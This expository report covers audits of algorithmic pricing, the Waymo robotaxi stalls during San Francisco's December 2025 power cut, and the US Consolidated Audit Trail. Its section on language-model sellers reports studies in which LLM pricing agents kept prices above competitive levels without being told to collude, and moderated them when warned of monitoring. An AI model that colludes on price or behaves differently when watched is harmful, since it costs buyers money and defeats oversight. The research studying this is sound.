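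| Learning seller's price | Chance that the random seller charges more | Learning seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| Just below 1 | 37% | 0.37 |

The learning seller earns p × c/p = c, the same amount at any price p from 0.37 to just below 1. If the random seller makes its highest prices very slightly more likely, a price just below 1 becomes the best choice, and the learning seller settles on it.

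The random seller then gets the customer whenever its own price is lower, which happens in 63% of rounds. Its average profit is

∫ p × (c/p²) dp, from c to 1, = c ln(1/c)

This reaches its maximum of 1/e when c is also 1/e. Each seller therefore earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed nearly the same figures for markets with up to 200 possible prices, but they had no general formula for the best distribution.

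The learning seller passes the audit because no other price would have earned it more. The random seller fails badly. The learning seller always charges just below 1, say 0.99, so the random seller could have charged 0.98 every time, sold to every buyer and earned 0.98 instead of 0.37. Its regret is the difference, 0.61. It doesn't take this profit because the learning seller would soon respond with a lower price, and the two would undercut each other until neither earned much.

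An auditor who examined only the learning seller would correctly report no regret, even though buyers were paying 0.74 for something that should cost them almost nothing. Both sellers earn the same amount, so the auditor couldn't tell from the learning seller's profits which seller was at fault, and the regulator has to audit both to find the problem.

The random seller doesn't have to be clever or ill-intentioned to keep prices high. If it picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the learning seller's best price is 0.50. The learning seller then earns 0.25, the random seller earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375 on average, which is about half as much as before but still far above the competitive price.

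### Is it collusion?

Economists have usually held that collusion depends on threats, with each seller keeping its price high because it expects the others to punish a price cut. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that this definition may be too narrow. The random seller can't threaten anyone because it never reacts, and neither seller could gain much by switching to another algorithm.

In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (February 2026), Hartline replied that the outcome is non-competitive but is not collusion. Collusion takes at least two participants, and the learning seller has only responded as well as it can to the demand it faces. If that counted as collusion, a seller in its position would have no innocent way to set prices. Hartline also rejected the claim that the random seller is behaving reasonably, because exploiting how a competitor will respond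 over time is what regulators need to prevent.

Hartline's distinction seems right about blame, and it matters in court, where liability usually depends on an agreement. It makes no difference to the buyers, who pay 0.74 either way. Hartline accepts that regulators would have to act against both manipulative sellers and naive ones who don't optimise their prices, and that this could be difficult in practice. The regret test identifies both without distinguishing between them. But it would also mean penalising a small landlord for being bad at setting rents, which is hard to justify unless good pricing software is cheap and easy to use.

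### Passing with an inflated cost

Auditing every seller still leaves a gap, because the auditor may not know the sellers' costs. Under Hartline, Long and Zhang's test, the auditor sets a range of possible costs and uses whichever one makes the seller's regret lowest. A seller can then pass the test by acting as if its costs were higher than they are.

In the earlier example with two different products, the sellers' true costs are 0.10 and 0.20. If they charge the collusive prices of 0.60 and 0.66, both have regret. But 0.60 would be the first seller's best price if its cost were 0.26, and 0.66 would be the second's if its cost were 0.38. An auditor who considered those costs possible would pass both sellers.

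The 2025 paper found the same weakness in simulations of sellers that used Q-learning, a common method for learning by trial and error. The sellers' prices settled above the competitive level. The audit correctly gave them high regret when the range of costs was narrow and accurate, but low regret when the range extended far above their true cost. Hartline and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry. This would make the test less simple, and part of its appeal was that the auditor needed only the seller's pricing data.

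Landlords' costs would be especially hard to measure. Letting an apartment today means giving up the chance of a better-paying tenant next month, and the value of that chance depends on what other landlords charge. If they all keep rents high, waiting is worth more, so a landlord could honestly report a high cost that exists only because rents aren't competitive. Comparing landlords' reported costs would expose a single landlord who exaggerated, but not a city where high rents had raised every landlord's costs.

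### Language models as sellers

Sellers can also use language models to set prices, without having to train them for a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pairs of GPT-4 sellers reached prices above the competitive level even though their instructions never mentioned collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and two sets of instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit, but one added that it shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other that lowering prices usually increases sales volume.

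Prices averaged 0.57 under the first set of instructions and −0.17 under the second, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. An auditor who read the first set would find no mention of competitors or collusion.

Garra then tried three remedies on the sellers given the first set of instructions. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced the average to 0.24. Deducting a penalty from profits when prices stayed high reduced it to 0.08, even though the models never saw the penalty formula. Adding a third seller with random prices brought it below the competitive level for the new market. With only seven runs of each kind, the exact figures are uncertain, but they give little reason to rely on warnings alone.

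How a seller uses a model can matter as much as the instructions. Bichler and colleagues compared two set-ups in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two sellers could keep prices well above cost when their models received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both models instead received a summary of past results every 25 rounds and set probabilities for the next 25. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine more than the model and its instructions.

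### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, whereas real competitors often buy from different providers. Lee put four sellers in each market and tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four providers, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee's index measures profit instead of price, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

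| The four sellers | Average profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

A low profit index doesn't always mean that sellers are competing. The GPT sellers' prices rose so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which lowered the sellers' profits and harmed customers even more.

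Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Of the seven mixtures Lee tested, only the one with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the average for single-model markets, and it came close to the competitive outcome. The most collusive market of all mixed Gemini and Claude. After a correction for the number of tests, most of the differences could be due to chance, so the individual rankings deserve little weight.

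The DeepSeek results show that testing a model only against itself can be misleading. In that test, DeepSeek's index was a fairly mild 0.24, but in a market with two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers' own index was 0.87. The Gemini sellers started with high prices and soon stopped cutting them, while the DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and took many of their customers. The Gemini sellers' index was only 0.59, so a regulator who targeted the sellers keeping prices high would find the ones that gained less from it.

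A regret audit would probably catch many of these sellers one at a time. Lee calculates that when all four charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round if the others don't react, so each seller that keeps charging the monopoly price has regret of at least 0.14 per round. But many of the Claude and Gemini sellers stopped changing their prices after the first 30 rounds, so their records would contain little evidence of what other prices would have earned. The 2024 audit couldn't assess such a seller, but the 2025 version could, and its pessimistic assumptions would count against a seller that never tried other prices.

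Other differences between sellers weakened collusion more consistently. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several using DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two patient sellers, instructed to consider long-term profit, raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one of them prioritized immediate profit, and 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices.

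A patient language model paired with a Q-learning seller raised prices by only 2% to 8%. A large and a small version of the same model raised prices by 21% despite their difference in size, because the large one led and the small one followed. The increase was 36% with three sellers, higher than with two, but fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

Keppo and colleagues see the result on data access as support for the government's case against RealPage. The result supports the general idea that sellers find it harder to keep prices high when they can't see what competitors are doing. But the experiment limited one seller's access, while the judgment restricts how RealPage may use other owners' nonpublic data for all its customers. The experiment also withheld the competitor's past prices, whereas landlords can still look up one another's advertised rents.

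## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Decisions can also combine badly within a single company. Waymo is both provider and operator, because it builds the software for its robotaxis and runs the taxi service. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars, following a rule that made sense for one car on its own, stopped in the road and stayed there.

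### From a substation fire to blocked streets

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) wrote one. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

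| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots are losing power |
| About 5 p.m. | Cars' requests for help from remote staff rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
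| After 5:14 p.m. | A stalled Waymo car stops an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| After 5:32 p.m. | Another blocks a fire crew on its way to a burning building |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled robotaxis than at any other time that day |

Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets, probably because cars already out still had to cross junctions with no working traffic lights to reach a depot or parking space.

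Mobile network failures may have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals, and a car without a connection can't get remote help. But Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, and most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves, so a complete loss of contact is unlikely to be the main explanation. A weak connection could still have slowed some replies.

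### How a cautious rule overloads the staff

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

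A simple queue with invented numbers shows why success in small power cuts is weak evidence about large ones. There are 900 cars on the road and 30 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request. On average, a car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for a free staff member, the cars would send about 43 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 30.

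The queue grows until so many cars are stuck in it that the rest make only 30 requests a minute. Once the staff are fully busy, each request stops a car for

W = N / c − Z

minutes, where N is the number of cars, c is the number of requests that the staff can answer per minute, and Z is how many minutes a car drives between requests. Here W is 900/30 − 20, or 10 minutes, and 300 cars are standing still at any moment. The table shows what happens with other numbers. It ignores random bunching of requests.

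| Cars | Remote staff | Minutes of driving between requests | Minutes stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 900 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| 1,800 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 900 | 60 | 20 | 1 | 43 |
| 900 | 30 | 40 | 1 | 22 |

Doubling the fleet from 450 to 900 cars multiplies the number of stopped cars by 14, even though the cars themselves are the same in the first and second rows. An auditor who tested one car at a dark signal would see it stop, send a request, get an answer within a minute and cross safely. A test with 450 cars would also go well.

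On real streets, unlike in this queue, stopped cars can block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If a remote worker answers the second car in a line, it still can't move until someone releases the first. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suspected that companies lack good systems for deciding which requests to answer first, and that treating each car as independent could make the gridlock harder to clear. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

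Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it had on duty that evening. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), a June bill analysis, puts the number at about 70 at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, though not all the cars are on the road at once. It also cites Bogg and Birrell, who found that supervision works best with five to seven automated vehicles per person. But they studied people who watch vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's staff answer questions when a car sends them. Whether 70 people are enough depends mostly on how many cars can need help in the same few minutes, which neither figure shows.

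### 7,000 crossings, 1,593 stops and 63 retrievals

Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote after a public hearing in March 2026 that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

The 1,500 can't be a number of cars. Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they logged 1,593 "stoppage events", nearly two per car. The CPUC defines an event as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, so a car that got stuck at three junctions counts three times.

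Waymo said that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 stops, which matches the number of retrievals the authority gave. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic when Waymo's staff collected them.

The 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 stops are also consistent with each other, because a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then crossed safely could appear in both totals. Not every stop happened at a dark signal. Waymo points out that the total includes cars held up by congestion or by other people's erratic driving, and that nobody can be sure without expert review whether a car needed the help it asked for. The 1,593 therefore overstates the number of stops caused by the confirmation rule. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one.

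The company and the city still disagree about how often police or fire crews moved Waymo's cars by hand. Waymo knew of two such cars, while the city's records show at least four incidents. Crews in the middle of an emergency may not have told the company, and the city thinks its own count is also too low.

### Who had which records

The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved public transport, including one vehicle delayed for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

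SFMTA nevertheless told the CPUC that the city's records were incomplete. City staff create them to run emergency and transport services, not to evaluate robotaxis. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and the staff handling them had little time to document stalled cars. It was also hard to separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. The city counted the robotaxis that blocked its crews but gave no figure for human drivers who did the same.

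| Organisation | What its records cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its cars' stops, and their requests for help | Most of the effects on ambulances, fire crews and buses |
| PG&E | Where and when the power failed | What happened on the streets |
| Fire department | Dispatch and arrival times, with three incidents involving Waymo | Why the cars stopped, and incidents that nobody wrote down |
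| Emergency management department | 911 calls and calls to Waymo's hotline | What was happening at Waymo's end of the line |
| SFMTA | Reports from the public and from transport staff | Stops that nobody reported |
| CPUC | Waymo's detailed, confidential stoppage reports | The city's dispatch records |

Measuring how much the stalled cars delayed emergency services would require matching Waymo's stops with the city's dispatch records by time and place. The city cannot do this because Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed reports. At first the company withheld even the total. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's lawyer cited "trade secret" concerns at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Three weeks later Waymo published the total voluntarily, without giving up its claim to keep such data confidential in future. At the March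 hearing it still wouldn't disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. American stock exchanges and brokers have to contribute to a shared record of trading, but robotaxi companies and cities have no similar shared record.

The overload would have been easier to discover. Waymo had all the information it needed to simulate a few hundred cars requesting help at once, and an outside auditor with access to Waymo alone could have asked for that test. Such an audit would probably have found the weakness if it covered the whole fleet and the staff who support it, though measuring the harm to other people also requires the city's records. There had also been a warning on 8 June 2025, when city dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response.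 Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### What crash records can't show

In its account of the power cut, Waymo cited more than 100 million miles of driverless travel and "a record of improving road safety". Such claims usually rest on crash statistics. According to the Assembly committee, companies that run automated vehicles have reported 218 crashes with injuries to the federal government since 2021. Of those, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. The companies also reported two deaths. These totals cover every company and include no comparison with human drivers on similar roads, so they cannot establish that Waymo's cars are safer.

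Even perfect evidence on crashes would not show how long cars would wait in a larger fleet. A fleet of 900 cars has about the same crash rate per mile as a fleet of 450 if the extra cars drive under the same conditions, so an auditor can learn a good deal about a large fleet's crash rate from a smaller one. Waiting times, however, depend on fleet size. In the invented queue, they stayed at one minute for 450 cars but rose to ten minutes for 900.

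Crash records also leave out harm caused by a car that is standing still. The ambulance's 40-minute delay would not count as a crash, whatever happened to the patient. A company judged only on crashes therefore has a reason to make its cars stop whenever they are unsure. If Waymo instead lets its cars cross dark junctions without asking, they will block fewer streets but may hit more people. An auditor assessing such a change needs the crash figures and the length and location of stops.

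Testing a single car can reveal some failures. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A test with one car and a closed lane could reveal that problem.

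### Waymo's repairs and the next traffic jam

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as having lost power. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, said at the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a sensible repair because, in the invented queue, halving the number of requests works about as well as doubling the staff.

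But it addresses only one reason for cars to get stuck together. On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo's cars got stuck in the crowds and added to the gridlock. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how some ran out of battery while idling and blocked traffic for hours. Information about dark signals would not have helped these cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual controls for moving a stranded car had reportedly not worked as designed, and asked for proof that automated vehicles could cope with large incidents (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

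Waymo has since begun to take its cars off the road when it expects trouble. It suspended its Bay Area service during flooding on 18 November (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and paused again in San Francisco on 23 November, ahead of more storms. Barmann (2026) notes in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo's cars had caused some traffic backups during the earlier flooding. Pausing is a reasonable response to forecast storms, but earthquakes come without a forecast. Smith also objects to pausing as a permanent solution, because hospital staff and night-shift cleaners still have to travel in bad conditions.

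### The rules California adopted in 2026

San Francisco can't write its own rules for robotaxis, because the state regulates them. California has now adopted several measures that are relevant to what happened in December.

| Measure | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier law, AB 1777 | An emergency hotline that staff answer within 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| New DMV regulations | Companies must direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's order and report immobilised vehicles; the DMV can limit a company's fleet size | Adopted 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in |
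| A new law, SB 1246 | Companies must tell local authorities at once about hazardous fleetwide failures, send technicians when emergency officials ask, and give the state data every quarter | 1 July 2028 |

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes a required safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. A good safety case could include a test of what happens when the whole fleet needs help at once. The minimum test mileage, 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars, is a poor substitute for such a test, because a small fleet can drive that far without overloading the people who help it.

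The response deadlines specify the right results, but a company can meet them in an emergency only if it has spare capacity. A car that is waiting for remote staff, or stuck behind another car, can't leave an area within two minutes. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on 20 December, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car in the way.

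SB 1246 comes closest to regulating the overload itself. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the enacted law, which requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. The strength of this requirement depends largely on how regulators interpret "maximum". If it means the number of sessions that the staff can handle, the company in the invented example needs only 30 connections and can still have 300 cars standing in the road. If it means the number of cars that might need help at once, the requirement is much stronger, though it would still cover only the connections and not the staff to answer them.

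An earlier version of the bill would have required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. The industry's trade association argued that the state should first see how well the 30-second rule works, and the official summary of the final law contains no such ratio. A fixed ratio could be wasteful on an ordinary day and still too low if every car needed help at once. A test under realistic load would let each company choose between hiring more staff and reducing how often its cars request help.

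SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a maximum fine under SB 1246 of $10,000 per vehicle for blocking emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. Cities will also be able to sue companies that break the law.

### Are joint tests required?

Besides requesting data, SFMTA asked the CPUC to require every robotaxi company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and test it with them, first in discussion exercises and then, if the agencies asked, on the road. Neither the DMV's announcement of its regulations nor the official summary of SB 1246 mentions joint exercises with emergency services or other robotaxi companies. The DMV does require companies to update their plans for dealing with first responders every year and to meet training requirements,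 but training a fire crew to move one car does not test the response to hundreds of stopped cars.

The CPUC hasn't filled the gap either. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers subjects such as permit exemptions and airports but has no heading for emergency planning. The proceeding remains open. SFCTA and a neighbouring county's transport authority are developing emergency protocols under a federal grant, and city supervisors have asked Waymo to take part.

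Testing several companies together will matter more as the number of fleets grows. The Assembly committee describes Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy automated vehicles commercially in California, but six companies have permits to test them without a driver, and San Francisco expects more of them on its streets. Even if two companies each have enough remote staff for their own fleets, a car from company A could stop behind a stalled car from company B, and A's staff might be unable to move it even if they answer immediately. A dispatcher with a blocked street would have to call two hotlines, and both companies' cars might depend on the same mobile network. Each company could pass a realistic test of its own fleet without discovering these problems.

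SFMTA wants such cooperation to be mandatory because, in its experience, companies work most closely with local agencies while waiting for a permit decision.

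## The shared record of trading on US stock markets

US stock markets have the kind of shared record that San Francisco lacked after its power cut. Exchanges and brokers have to report what they do with every order, and a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, links their reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, first proposed the audit trail on 26 May 2010, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. SEC staff were still trying to reconstruct a crash that had happened 20 days earlier.

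### The crash of 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

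Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but ended it with only about 200 more than they started with. This reselling counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

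A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute whatever the program does, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, including the program's own sale. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.09m)

and the program sells 9% of it. With B at 10,000:

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
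|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Keep growing |

An auditor who tested the program on recorded data from an ordinary day would have found that it sold 9% of the volume, as instructed. The test would not have shown the loop, because recorded volume doesn't react to the program. Waymo could have simulated its overload with its own data, but to simulate the loop, the mutual fund company would have needed to know how its competitors' programs behaved.

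Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the corresponding shares. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. E-mini prices steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because there were too few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

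The five-second pause worked before anyone knew who was selling or why, which shows that regulators can sometimes limit the combined effect of many programs without understanding any of them. Later that month Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told a Senate committee that the agency was working with exchanges on similar pauses for individual stocks.

### Nearly five months to reconstruct half an hour

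The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported that Schapiro thanked staff for "scouring the data, interviewing market participants and reconstructing the events".

The futures data were easier to work with because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, whose records identified the account on each side of every trade. Shares traded in many places, and their records were in separate systems. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the main system for requesting data from brokers, the "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it can't show orders that someone changed or cancelled. Other systems recorded orders, but staff had to convert the records to a common format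 and match them, and some had no common field to match on.

The argument continued after the report was finished. Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected that the fund's program never sent market orders, which trade immediately at whatever price buyers are offering. If the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, it is hard to see how it drove the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the program's orders were market orders. That is a good answer to Nanex's factual claim, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall the program caused. Other researchers found unusual signs of trouble in the order flow hours before the program started.

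Kirilenko and colleagues studied whether high-frequency traders worsened the crash by changing their behaviour, and found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings agree with the joint report but do not independently confirm it, because an early version of the research was one of the report's sources.

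In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with "spoofing" the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, though how much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on completed trades, so his cancelled orders would not appear in it.

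### Following one order

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database that tracks orders for stocks and listed options. It is run by a subsidiary of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. Every exchange has to report to it, and so does every broker that belongs to an exchange or to FINRA. Investors report nothing themselves. A firm submits a record whenever it receives or creates an order, sends it elsewhere, changes it, cancels it or executes it.

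Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. A passes the order to a larger broker, B, which splits it between exchanges X and Y.

| Step | Event | Who reports it | Seconds after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A receives the order for 1,000 shares | A | 0.010 |
| 2 | A sends it to B | A | 0.050 |
| 3 | B receives it | B | 0.035 |
| 4 | B sends 600 to X and 400 to Y | B | 0.060 |
| 5 | X receives 600 | X | 0.081 |
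| 6 | Y receives 400 | Y | 0.082 |
| 7 | X executes 600 | X | 0.083 |
| 8 | Y executes 100 | Y | 0.084 |
| 9 | Y cancels the other 300 at B's request | Y | 0.900 |

None of the four organisations has a complete record of the order. X, for instance, knows that B wanted 600 shares but not that a customer of A wanted 1,000. The database connects the reports in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". It uses order codes to match A's record of sending the order with B's record of receiving it, then matches B's records with the exchanges' in the same way. Every record in the chain gets a common identifier, so a regulator can retrieve the order's whole history at once.

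Step 3 seems to happen before step 2 because B's clock is 20 milliseconds slow. Current rules allow brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, or by up to a second if they record only manual events. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to put these limits in its own rules. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for three years.

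The slow clock does no harm here, since B can't have received the order before A sent it. Clock errors matter more when a regulator wants to know whether one firm's program reacted to another's. If each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds, the regulator can't tell from the recorded times alone which of two brokers acted first unless those times are more than 100 milliseconds apart. Trading programs can react much faster than that. Events on a single exchange are easier to put in order, because the exchange times them all itself.

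The trail also gives each customer a code that stays the same at every broker. The broker scrambles the customer's tax number before sending it, and the central system scrambles the result again to produce the code. Suppose the customer in the example had also placed large sell orders through broker C to push the price down, then cancelled them once the purchase through broker A went through. Broker A would see an ordinary purchase, and broker C would see some ordinary cancellations. Someone with the whole trail could see that both came from the same customer and investigate possible spoofing. Regulators also use the trail for routine surveillance across markets and to reconstruct events like the flash crash.

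The audit trail is a working example of verification across several operators. It can link customers across competing brokers because the brokers must report in a common format. By contrast, pymetrics's records could link applicants across employers only because one vendor served them all.

### Ten times as many records

In 2012 the SEC adopted the rule requiring the trail, and in 2016 it approved the exchanges' plan for it. Brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. The exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

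By 2024 the audit trail was far bigger than planned. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the SEC estimated the annual operating cost at $55.8 million. In 2024 the trail took in 154 trillion records, and the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The cost per million records was therefore about $1.60, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original figures. The overrun came mainly from the number of records. Falling computing costs would have reduced the cost per record under almost any management.

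Much of the growth in market data is in options, where the median number of quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that exchanges have proposed leaving the quotes of options market makers out of the record. This would save money, but quotes are evidence of when buyers and sellers withdraw from a market, which is important for explaining a crash.

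The exchanges' budget for 2026 is about $156 million. In December 2025 they proposed further savings, which the law firm Katten put at $55 to $73 million a year. The SEC approved the proposal in March 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

### Whose names, and whose money

Some critics object to the government collecting a record of everybody's trades at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* describes the trail as one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. Others worry that the data could be stolen. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, calling the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data has strengthened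 that argument.

The SEC has gradually relaxed its requirements for collecting personal details. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US customers. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the exchanges delete the old data. A regulator who wants a name now has to ask a broker for it.

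This is a small loss for studying a crash, because what matters is which orders came from the same customer. It slows an investigation of a particular person, but only slightly if the broker replies promptly. The privacy objection is weaker now but remains. The customer code still connects a person's trades at every broker, and the American Securities Association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order* calls it "Orwellian".

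The dispute over funding has changed the system more. In 2023 the SEC approved a scheme that let exchanges pass all their costs for the trail on to their members, mostly brokers. The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association sued. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the scheme but left the trail itself in place. According to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025), the court objected that the exchanges could pass on the costs while keeping control of the system, and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The first objection seems sound, because exchanges that pay nothing have little reason to keep the budget down.

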